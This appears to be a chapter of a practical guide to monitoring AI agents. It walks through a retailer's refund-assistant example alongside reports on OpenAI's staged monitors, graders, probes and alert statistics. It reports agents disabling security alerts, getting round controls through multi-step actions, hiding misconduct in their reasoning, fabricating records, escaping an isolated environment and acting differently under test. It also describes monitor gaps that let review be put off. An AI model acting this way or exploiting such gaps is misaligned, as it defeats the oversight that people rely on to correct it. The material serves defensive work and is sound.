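Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can be a useful record if the retailer has access to it. Suppose the assistant wrote in its reasoning on Tuesday that a supervisor had approved the refund and that the returns page included vouchers. The analyst would know at once to check the page. She would also see that the assistant seems to have treated approval for £140 as approval for any amount, which no other record would show.

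This still doesn't prove why the assistant paid £190. A model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its answers, so the reasoning can leave out something that affected the decision or give a plausible explanation that had little to do with it. Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a system might misrepresent its intentions if it can tell it is being monitored.

Some researchers see early promise in monitoring models' chains of thought but want more work on how to build and use the monitors. They expect that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep agents monitorable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

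An analyst can test an explanation by using Tuesday's records to rerun the conversation in a copy of the system that can't move real money. She runs it a hundred times with the old returns page and a hundred times with the current one. She needs many runs because the model can respond differently to the same input. She also needs the same instructions, model version and settings, such as temperature, which affects how much the model's answers vary.

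If the assistant pays £190 in 62 runs with the old page and in 3 with the current one, the old page is very likely a large part of the cause. Replacing it won't be enough, though, because the assistant still overpaid in 3 runs without it. If the assistant overpays about equally often with both pages, the analyst should look for another cause, even if the assistant's written reasoning sounded sensible.

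## Automatic checks on outputs and actions

Once an organisation has rules and records, software can check far more of a model's work than people could read. Most teams need several kinds of check, because each kind misses different violations.

| Kind of check | What goes in | What comes out | Cost and delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fields from a record, such as an amount | Pass or fail | Almost nothing, within milliseconds | Misses anything its author didn't foresee |
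| Trained classifier | A message, or the model's internal activity | A score for one kind of problem | Low, usually a fraction of a second | Misses unfamiliar wording and flags harmless text that resembles a violation |
| Model grader | The policy and an output | A verdict, usually with a reason | An extra model call, often several seconds | Misreads the policy or lacks a fact it needs |
| Comparison with usual behaviour | Weeks of activity records | A measure of how unusual today's activity is | Low for each event, but it needs a history | Flags legitimate changes and accepts habitual violations |
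| Judgement of a whole trajectory | The request, tool calls, results and any reasoning, in order | A verdict on what the run is leading to | Highest, from seconds to many minutes | Comes too late, or the run is too long to read properly |

### Fixed rules and classifiers

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and an analyst can see why it raised an alert. However, a rule that searches for amounts above £140 will miss a promise such as "don't worry, you'll get everything back".

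A trained classifier handles this better. Developers train it on many labelled examples, some with the problem and some without, so that it can score new text for that problem. Oracle A-Team, a technical blog from the software company, describes classifiers for harmful content, personal information and prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions.

The team then has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Lowering the retailer's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would have caught the promise in the grinder case, but it might also have flagged hundreds of replies that only explained how refunds work. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

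A classifier also has to receive the right text. Oracle A-Team warns developers not to assume that a guardrail inspects every call to a model, and advises them to pass retrieved documents and tool results through it as well as users' messages. If the retailer checks only what customers type, it will miss an instruction to the assistant hidden in a product review.

Providers can also run classifiers on a model's internal activity. As a model processes each token, which is a word or part of a word, it computes a large set of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in these numbers. It adds little computation because the model has already done most of the work. A retailer that rents a model over the internet generally can't build its own probes, since providers rarely give customers the activations.

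*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares probes from two AI companies. Anthropic's probes use every layer of the model, judge a question and its answer together, and look for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's probes use a single middle layer, judge only the input, and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind found that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time against every method it tried. Both companies were trying to catch people misusing a model, and neither studied whether a model could learn during training to avoid triggering a probe. That question matters more when the agent itself may be at fault.

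### Model graders

A model grader can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it down. A retailer, for example, can give the grader its refund policy, its returns page and a conversation, and ask whether the assistant promised money without authority. The grader usually gives a reason with its verdict, which helps analysts decide where to look first.

Graders make mistakes that a fixed rule wouldn't. If the retailer gives the grader the 2023 returns page without saying it is out of date, the grader will probably approve the £190 promise. The grader may also give different verdicts on the same conversation, so the retailer might run it three times on expensive cases and send any disagreement to a person. The grader also reads the customer's messages, so a customer could try to sway it by claiming that a reviewer has already cleared the conversation.

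The choice of model affects how much a grader catches. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI found that monitors using its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors using two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the advantage came from the monitors' instructions, which it had optimised for Sol. A team considering a cheaper grader should therefore adapt the instructions to it before comparing it with the more expensive one.

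### How often the checks are wrong

To judge a check, a team needs to know what share of violations it catches and what share of compliant cases it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). Companies don't always publish these rates. Diario TI points out that OpenAI gave no numerical detection rates when it described its monitors in October 2026.

Some companies report accuracy instead. SafetyKit uses OpenAI's models to check marketplace listings and other content against written policies. It claims more than 95 per cent accuracy in its own tests, according to a customer story published by OpenAI (2025). If 20 listings in every 1,000 break the rules, a system that approved everything would be 98 per cent accurate. A system with 95 per cent accuracy would make 50 mistakes. It might catch all 20 violations and wrongly flag 50 acceptable listings, or miss all 20 and wrongly flag 30. Buyers should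 ask how many of the mistakes are missed violations and how many are wrongly flagged listings.

The share of violations caught can mislead in the same way, because a check that blocks everything catches every violation. When Kang and colleagues' checking model couldn't see the conversation, it came close to blocking everything, including legitimate changes.

The retailer can measure both rates itself. Suppose supervisors read 400 old conversations and find 100 in which the assistant made an unauthorised promise. The grader flags 88 of these and 9 of the other 300, so it catches 88 per cent of the violations and has a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. Because the test included only 100 violations, the share the grader would catch in similar conversations could plausibly be from about 80 to 93 per cent.

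Conversations in use may differ from those in the test. The supervisors may have picked out the obvious promises and missed the subtle ones, in which case the grader was never tested on those. Customers who want money will try wording that wasn't in the test. A seasonal offer can also introduce promises the supervisors had never seen.

Some activity may never reach the check. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports they found that about 10 per cent of the traffic that should have been monitored from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the retailer had a gap of that size and violations were spread evenly, a grader that caught 88 per cent of the violations in the activity it reviewed would catch only about 79 per cent of all violations. METR and Redwood examined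 the version OpenAI used until 21 July, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

Another problem with testing the model itself is that it may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong rate of respecting warnings. The retailer could use such a test to choose between two assistants, but shouldn't use it to predict the number of unauthorised refunds.

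### Blocking first or reviewing afterwards

A blocking check can prevent harm, but it delays every legitimate answer and wrongly blocks some. Two seconds of grading before every reply would make a chat feel slow. Many assistants also display text as they produce it, so by the time a grader has the complete reply, the customer has read most of it.

Reviewing afterwards leaves time for slower and better checks. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended. The drawback is that the retailer may have paid a refund before anyone learns that the refund broke the rules.

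Oracle offers both options on some of its dedicated services. In "Inform" mode, the guardrail reports what it finds and lets the text through. In "Block" mode, it stops the text. Oracle A-Team explains that for other models, the guardrail only returns a result, and the customer's own application has to act on it by blocking the text, removing part of it, warning the user or sending it to a reviewer. The guardrail has no effect if a developer calls it but forgets to use the result.

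The retailer would do well to run a new check in Inform mode for a few weeks and have someone read what it flags. It can then switch to blocking where the check is rarely wrong and the harm is hard to undo, as with payments, and leave checks on tone in Inform mode. It also has to decide what happens when a check crashes or takes too long. Payments should probably wait, but an answer about opening hours can go ahead.

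Inform mode works only if someone receives the alert. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. Agents should therefore have no control over alerts about their own work.

### Violations spread over many steps

Suppose a man finds a customer's order number on a discarded parcel. He asks the retailer's assistant to change the email address on her account, then to send a copy of her latest invoice, and then to refund £90 as an emailed gift card. The retailer permits all three requests, so each one passes when checked on its own. Together, they let the man take £90 and see the details on the customer's invoice.

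OpenAI ran into this problem with a model that could work alone for long periods, and paused its internal use. In one case, the model got round a security control through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that a monitor for long runs has to cover both "is this action allowed?" and "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

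To answer that, a grader needs the original request, any limits the user set, and the tool calls and results in order. The retailer might have it check who will end up with the money or data, whether that person placed the order, and what the assistant did after a tool refused a request. Once the team has seen the gift-card trick, it can write a fixed rule that holds gift cards for two days after the email address changes. That rule would be cheaper and more reliable than a grader, but a grader is more useful for sequences of actions that nobody has thought of yet.

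Single-step checks also produce more false alarms as runs get longer. Suppose a check wrongly flags one permitted step in 200. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that takes 200 permitted steps has about a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A grader that can see the whole run is more likely to recognise that an odd-looking step had a good reason.

Rereading a whole run after every step takes a lot of compute. For a 100-step run with steps of about equal length, the grader would read the equivalent of 5,050 steps. Reading the run once at the end covers only 100 steps, but comes too late to stop anything. A team can compromise by having the grader read the run every ten steps and before any payment, which would mean about 550 steps plus the extra checks on payments.

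The timing of these readings can leave an agent's work unchecked. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood found OpenAI's monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off its review indefinitely. By October, OpenAI was also checking its most sensitive work whenever an agent summarised its earlier steps to free up memory, and was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

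The evidence that trajectory monitoring works is encouraging but limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no figures. The model also didn't always misbehave in the same way during the replays, which makes it harder to compare the results before and after.

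The severity ratings deserve some scepticism too. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no damage, but another organisation might have rated the miss as more severe.

### OpenAI's staged pipeline

An organisation can reduce the cost of checking by running cheap checks on everything and expensive ones only on what the cheap checks flag. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes such a system for the company's own research.

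Activation classifiers run on every token a model produces and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive than the last. The investigators check the model's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they're still unsure whether the agent crossed a boundary. If both stages took the full time, an agent could continue for an hour after the system detected the concern.

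OpenAI had previously monitored mainly internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools. The August system became compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever anyone used its Astra model with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

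A staged system can lose violations at every stage. If the classifiers flag 95 per cent of violations, and each of two later stages passes on 90 per cent of the violations it receives, only 77 per cent reach a person. Because the later stages check only what the classifiers flag, the classifiers need to be very sensitive, even if they raise many false alarms.

OpenAI dealt with part of this problem in an update on 29 October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The update describes a system with four layers: activation probes, a model that reviews recent activity, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation that draws on further evidence. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewing model now also receives a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag.

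This sample shows roughly how many violations the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three violations in it, the probes have probably missed around 60 in all, and more if the reviewer missed some too. The sample is less useful for rare violations. If the probes have missed only ten, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them will be in the sample.

OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic now skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. If the reviewer flags something, the investigating agent can read the monitored agent's earlier work and run code in an isolated environment to test what happened. For sensitive work, the last layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records, which helps when the monitored agent's account is incomplete or wrong.

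OpenAI doesn't reduce a model's reward in training when a monitor flags its behaviour. NDTV Profit explains that the company had seen agents learn to hide misconduct in their reasoning while still misbehaving, and it doesn't want to teach them to evade its monitors. The policy keeps the monitor more useful, but flagged behaviour can still earn a reward, so OpenAI needs another way to discourage it.

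The system has caught at least one real problem. In September, it flagged a model that had reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to be isolated. It did so within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. One success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but it is better evidence than a replay, because nobody knew beforehand what the monitor would have to find.

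The retailer could copy the design on a small scale. Code would check every refund, and a classifier would check every reply. A grader would then review whatever they flagged plus a random sample of the rest, and an analyst would see only what the grader couldn't clear.

### Comparing an agent with its usual behaviour

All these checks can catch only problems that someone has described in advance. Behavioural baselines are meant to find other problems by comparing what an agent does today with what it normally does. Security teams already use this method, called user and entity behaviour analytics, on employees' accounts. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security company Securonix, proposes extending it to agents.

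Software records an agent's normal activity for some weeks, including the tools it uses, the data it opens, how much it retrieves and who it interacts with. It then scores new activity by how much it differs from that pattern. Hunt gives the example of an agent that normally reads a few internal documents and summarises them for one team. If it starts retrieving far more sensitive data from systems it has never used, someone should investigate, even if the agent has permission to open every file.

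Some signals that work for employees are much weaker for agents. A 3 a.m. sign-in may mean that an employee's account has been compromised, but an agent may work all night. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an article by an executive at the security company Exabeam, adds that an agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds. The article recommends checking whether activity is unusual for that agent, though it says the agent's baseline may change at any point.

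It is hard to set a baseline for an agent's normal behaviour. An employee's habits usually change slowly, but an agent can get a new model, new instructions and a new tool within a week. Some agents also have no stable routine to learn. A general research assistant might read tax law in the morning and write code in the afternoon, and a baseline broad enough to include both would exclude very little.

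Suppose the retailer's assistant usually makes about 40 refunds a day, and the team sets an alert at 60. After Christmas, it makes 90 legitimate refunds a day, so the alert goes off every morning. The alert would never catch one refund a day that is £50 too large, because it only counts refunds. If the team built the baseline during a week when the assistant was already exceeding its limit, unapproved refunds would count as normal. Comparing the assistant with other copies of itself wouldn't help much, because copies with the same model and instructions are likely to make the same mistake.

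The retailer can reduce these problems by measuring behaviour that should stay fairly constant. The assistant's workload depends on customers, but it should almost never open staff records. The team can also keep a separate baseline for each task and start a new one after each update. Until the new baseline has enough history, the team should rely more on fixed rules and on people reading samples.

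Vendors make larger claims. According to DQ Channels, CrowdStrike says its new product learns the normal behaviour of both an agent and its owner, and flags unusual activity even when that activity violates no policy. DQ Channels reports no detection or false-positive rates for the product. Hunt and the Exabeam executive also work for companies that sell security products, and neither gives figures.

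Hunt acknowledges that an unusual pattern may mean misuse, a compromised agent, a gradual change in its configuration or a legitimate new use. An analyst who receives such an alert therefore has to find out whether the agent broke any rule. Baselines are probably worth having for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs. For a general-purpose agent, the team would probably achieve more by spending the same effort on trajectory checks.

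### Testing again after a change

A check that worked last month can fail this month because something around it has changed, which engineers call drift. Drift can happen gradually, as customers start asking for different things, or suddenly, when somebody updates a model, a prompt or a tool.

Tool changes can be the hardest to notice. Suppose the retailer's payments system reports amounts in pence, and the refund check flags any amount above 10,000. If an update switches the system to pounds, a £240 refund appears as 240 and the check passes it. No error appears, and the team might take the drop in alerts as good news.

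A monitor can also get worse when the model it watches changes, even if the monitor itself stays the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The Stack reports that, according to its model card, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave the company much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

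Teams therefore need to test again after changing the grader, its instructions or the tools, as well as after changing the assistant. It helps to use the same cases each time, so that differences between users and tasks can't explain a difference between two models. OpenAI takes a fixed set of real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' responses, so the agent's actions have no real effects. However, the model being tested may detect from inconsistencies in the simulated responses that the situation is artificial.

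The retailer could do this with its 400 labelled conversations. After a change to the grader, it can reuse the supervisors' labels and compare the new error rates with 88 and 3 per cent. A change to the assistant takes more work, because the new version will write different replies and a supervisor has to judge them. The retailer should also follow Oracle A-Team's advice to keep a guardrail on a fixed version where it can, so that a supplier's update doesn't change the check before anyone has tested it.

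Passing the test doesn't rule out rare failures. If the new assistant handles 300 typical conversations without breaking a rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean about ten violations a day across 1,000 refund conversations. The retailer might therefore give the new version to only a small share of its customers at first and have people read more of its conversations than usual.

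A fixed test also can't include failures that nobody has seen. The OpenAI alignment blog describes using reasoning models to read real interactions and look for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, even when the users haven't noticed anything wrong. At the retailer, such a sign might be a customer who asks about her voucher three times in different words and then gives up. If an analyst finds that the assistant misled her, they should add the conversation to the test set before the next update.

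## Sorting alerts and reviewing them by hand

A grader that did well in a test can still send analysts mostly false alarms, because violations are usually much rarer in real use. A quarter of the 400 conversations in the retailer's test contained an unauthorised promise. The grader flagged 97 conversations, 88 of them correctly, which is a precision of 91 per cent. If only 5 of 1,000 refund conversations on an ordinary day contain such a promise, a grader with the same error rates will flag four or five of them and about 30 harmless conversations, so its precision will drop to about 13 per cent.

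### The arithmetic of rare violations

At a larger scale, false alarms can take up a whole team's time. Suppose a provider's model produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 100 break its policy. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other outputs. It raises about 1,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real, so its precision is about 8 per cent. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 91 hours to review, which is a full day's work for twelve people, every day of the week.

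The general formula uses the share of outputs that break the policy (p), the share of violations the monitor catches (r) and the monitor's false-positive rate (f).

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

When violations are rare, p is tiny and 1 − p is almost 1, so f(1 − p) can exceed rp even when f is small. The table shows what happens when the provider changes r or f.

| Violations caught | Compliant outputs wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Precision | Hours of review | Violations missed |
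|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 91 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% | 92 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 16 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 180 | 44% | 15 | 20 |

Catching more violations barely changes the workload, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent reduces it by 75 hours a day. A higher alert threshold can achieve this, but it usually increases the number of missed violations, as in the last row.

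An analyst who sees eleven false alarms for every real violation may start closing alerts out of habit. If analysts wrongly close one in ten of the 90 real alerts each day, the provider acts on only 81 of its 100 daily violations. Reviewers can also misjudge serious alerts, as they did at OpenAI in June 2026, the month before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

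A quick first look can reduce the work. If analysts can close four in five alerts in 30 seconds each, and the rest then need the full five minutes, the daily total falls from 91 hours to about 27. Some of these quick decisions will be wrong, so a second analyst should reread a sample of the closed alerts.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how often a model breaks the rules. Counting all 1,090 alerts as violations would make violations seem eleven times as common as they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses this problem for language models that label content. When violations are rare, false positives inflate the measured rate much more than misses lower it. If the provider's false-positive rate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, there would be 200 more alerts a day, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the model's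 behaviour had got much worse.

The team can correct the measured rate by subtracting f and dividing the result by r − f. With the right values, this gives an estimate of 100 violations from the 1,090 alerts. But if the team uses 0.09 per cent for f when the true value is 0.1 per cent, the estimate rises to about 211. As a rule of thumb, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* applies a correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the provider's case, f is more than nine tenths of the measured rate, so the team would do better to count only the violations that people have confirmed.

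### Estimating what the monitor missed

The team can count its false alarms because somebody reads them, but the ten missed violations are much harder to count. They are spread among about 999,000 outputs that nobody reads, a rate of roughly 1 in 100,000.

A team can look for missed violations by reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If violations occur among these outputs at a rate q, the probability that a sample of n contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3 ÷ q. A team that reads n outputs and finds no violations can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

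To show that the violation rate is below 1 in 100,000, the provider would need to review about 300,000 outputs and find no violations. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours. The sample would probably contain a violation, though, because at the true rate it would contain three on average.

A sample small enough for the provider to review shows much less. Suppose its analysts spend 83 hours reading 1,000 unflagged outputs and find no violations. The violation rate among unflagged outputs could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 missed violations a day, so the monitor might be catching 90 per cent of violations or only 3 per cent.

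A model could read a much larger sample, as in OpenAI's 5 per cent check, but it would raise false alarms of its own. If it read 50,000 of the provider's unflagged outputs a day and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, someone would have to sort through about 50 more alerts a day to find, on average, one missed violation every two days.

#### Targeted sampling

The provider can review more cases where violations are more likely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses the inefficiency of random sampling when defects are very rare. Its method divides the data into groups, samples likely defects more heavily, and weights each result by the number of cases it represents. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this gives estimates with a smaller average squared error than either grouping the data or favouring likely defects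 alone.

Suppose 10,000 of the provider's outputs scored just below the alert threshold, and 8 of the 10 missed violations are among them. If analysts read 1,000 of these outputs, they will find 0.8 violations on average, compared with 0.01 if they read 1,000 chosen at random from all outputs. To estimate the number of violations in the group, they multiply the number they find by ten, because they read a tenth of the group.

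The other two violations are in a group of about 989,000 outputs with low scores. If analysts read 1,000 of those and find one violation, it counts as 989 in the estimate, which rises sharply. If they find none, the estimate leaves out both. If they skip the group, the estimate covers only violations that the monitor scored higher. A polite, well-written reply that promises money without authority might score close to zero, and a team that reads only high-scoring outputs would miss it.

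Teams can also save reviewers' time on questions where a grader is usually right. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs when a language model also rates every case. In one comparison, the model's ratings explained 80 per cent of the variation in human ratings for one group of cases and 10 per cent for another. Sampling the two groups at different rates, rather than the same rate, cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9 per cent. This saving is fairly small given the large difference in reliability, so a small team might reasonably use one rate.

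#### Planted test cases

A team can also plant violations and count how many the monitor flags. If the team plants 100 and the monitor catches 90, the monitor probably catches between 83 and 94 per cent of similar violations. This takes a few hours of work, while the random sample would need 25,000 hours.

The result depends on who wrote the test cases. People tend to write violations that are easy to imagine, which the monitor's developers often imagined too, so the test usually makes the monitor look better than it is. If a skilled attacker writes difficult cases, the monitor may look worse than it is in ordinary use. Analysts also need a private record of which cases are planted, so that they don't call a customer who doesn't exist or count the tests as real violations.

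In a December 2026 post, OpenAI describes giving AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave, including cases that people might not think of. The agents change the task, watch the model's response and adapt their next attempt. For example, they have caught models making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would detect the same behaviour. These audits show what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

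#### Reports from users and employees

Users sometimes report violations that the monitor missed, but only those they notice and mind. A customer is likely to complain if the assistant refuses them a refund but probably won't if it overpays them by £50, so a retailer that relied on complaints would think its assistant was too strict.

Reports can help the team estimate how much the monitor misses. Suppose customers complain about 20 unauthorised promises in a month, and the grader had already flagged 15 of them. If complaints were a fair sample of all such promises, the grader would be catching about 75 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because obvious promises are more likely both to trigger the grader and to be remembered by customers.

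Employees can also report problems, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a formal process for doing so. The company published it on 16 September 2026, along with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee may flag an incident to the safety and alignment teams. Investigators then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company.

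They put each case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. It sets no deadline for complex cases, which may involve notifying other organisations. OpenAI warns that the published reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The same is true of most collections of reports, including the retailer's complaints.

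### Deciding which alerts come first

An analyst with 30 alerts and three hours needs to know which to open first. Most teams use severity levels, which describe how much harm a violation would cause if the alert were correct. The retailer might use these four levels.

| Severity | Example | Who looks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The assistant forgets to record a reason for a £20 refund | An analyst reads a sample every week |
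| Moderate | It promises a customer £50 more than she is due | An analyst reads every case the same day |
| High | It has overpaid eleven customers since Saturday and is still doing it | An analyst looks at once and rings the manager who owns the refund policy |
| Critical | It is sending customers' addresses to a stranger | The on-call manager looks at once, at any hour |

The team needs to consider both how severe an alert is and how likely it is to be true. A 2 per cent chance that the assistant is leaking addresses deserves attention before a 95 per cent chance that it forgot to record a reason, but sorting only by the grader's confidence would put them in the opposite order.

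The level can also change as the analyst learns more. One £50 overpayment is a moderate problem, but if the analyst finds the same wording in ten other conversations, she has probably found a fault that will keep costing money. Grouping alerts by likely cause makes such patterns easier to see and lets her investigate the cause once instead of eleven times.

When the analyst escalates an alert to a lawyer or a manager, she may have to wait, especially on a Saturday night. The retailer should decide in advance how long she waits for an answer and what happens if none comes. For a possible leak of addresses, it would be sensible to suspend the assistant's access to customer records until somebody replies.

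False alarms limit how many alerts can page staff outside working hours. Diario TI reports that, in October 2026, OpenAI's monitors could page staff at any hour only about its frontier training runs. They paged staff about most other activity only during working hours, and OpenAI had turned paging off for internal use of its coding agent Codex. A problem outside a frontier training run that starts on a Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday. Where paging is on, high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI was working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert about it within 30 minutes.

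### When reviewers disagree

A team judges its monitor against people's verdicts, but people also disagree with each other. Suppose two of the retailer's supervisors separately review the same 200 alerts. They agree that 12 are violations and 168 are not, and disagree about the other 20, so they agree on 90 per cent of the alerts. But of the 32 alerts that at least one of them considers a violation, they agree on only 12.

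The supervisors' 90 per cent agreement looks high because most alerts are false, so two people who nearly always answered "false alarm" would agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. If each supervisor called 22 of the 200 alerts violations, they would agree by chance on about 80.4 per cent (0.11² + 0.89²). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.900 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), which is about 0.49. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

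The retailer should find out why the supervisors disagreed before settling each case by a vote. One may have checked the order and seen the voucher while the other didn't, in which case the review screen should show the voucher to everyone. They may also read the policy differently, for instance on whether "we'll sort this out for you" promises a refund. The policy's owner should decide that and add the example to the written rule. In other cases, one supervisor may have made a mistake because they were tired.

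For at least a sample of alerts, reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the grader's. The labelling model in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, for example, gives a label, a reason and a level of confidence. A plausible reason can sway a reviewer who has read 60 alerts that day, and the team may then mistake her agreement for independent evidence that the grader was right.

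### Using the verdicts to change the rules

If a team closes false alarms without changing the monitor, it will keep getting the same kinds. Suppose 400 of the provider's 1,000 daily false alarms come from answers that quote its policy. Making the monitor ignore such answers would save the team about 33 hours of review a day. But if 6 of the 90 real violations it catches also contain a quotation, the monitor would now miss those. The team could discover this before making the change by testing the new version on past violations.

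Reviewers' verdicts also cover only what the monitor flagged. A classifier trained only on those verdicts can get better at rejecting false alarms, but it won't learn about the kinds of violation it misses. Its training examples also have to include cases from samples, planted tests and user reports.

Sometimes a team needs to change more than the monitor. After its long-running model's failures in 2026, OpenAI built new tests based on those failures, improved the model's training for long tasks and gave users more visibility and control. It then restored limited access.

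### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from five months of monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. Tarre reports that the monitor used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and read the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. Staff did not routinely read the other conversations, which OpenAI said helped limit human review of private work.

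The monitor covered more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic from these agents, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. Over the five months, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff trying to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal of its own.

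About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day, which two teams can investigate properly. But "many" were tests, so the number of real violations is unclear and readers can't calculate the monitor's precision. The missing 0.1 per cent may also matter more than its size suggests, because agents in custom setups are the most likely to have unusual tools or permissions, and 0.1 per cent of 20 million trajectories would be 20,000.

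One alert led OpenAI to rewrite its developer prompt, the instructions that its developers had given the agent. The agent had tried several ways round a restriction before it switched to an approach that complied, and OpenAI concluded that the prompt's wording had encouraged this behaviour. After the rewrite, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop, so the wording was probably only part of the cause. If reviewers had just marked the alert as a real violation and closed it, the old prompt would have kept causing more violations.

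#### How much the figures prove

OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that people might have missed. The additional cases are good evidence that the monitor is useful. Matching the employees' reports is weaker evidence, because employees tend to report behaviour that is easy to notice. The number of reports also matters. If the monitor caught all of five reported cases, it could still be catching as few as 55 per cent of such cases, at 95 per cent confidence. With thirty reports, the lower limit would be about 90 per cent.

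Some readers objected that employees' reports couldn't show how well the monitor would perform against an agent trying to evade it. The OpenAI researcher who presented the work replied that the agent would first have to plan its evasion. He expected the monitor to detect such planning because the models' reasoning seemed easy to monitor and the models seemed unable to control it. He added that testing the monitor against deliberately hidden reasoning was a high priority.

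That reply was reasonable in March but has weakened since. Diario TI reports that, by October, OpenAI said its advanced models, including Astra, had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. A model with that ability might plan an evasion without writing the plan down.

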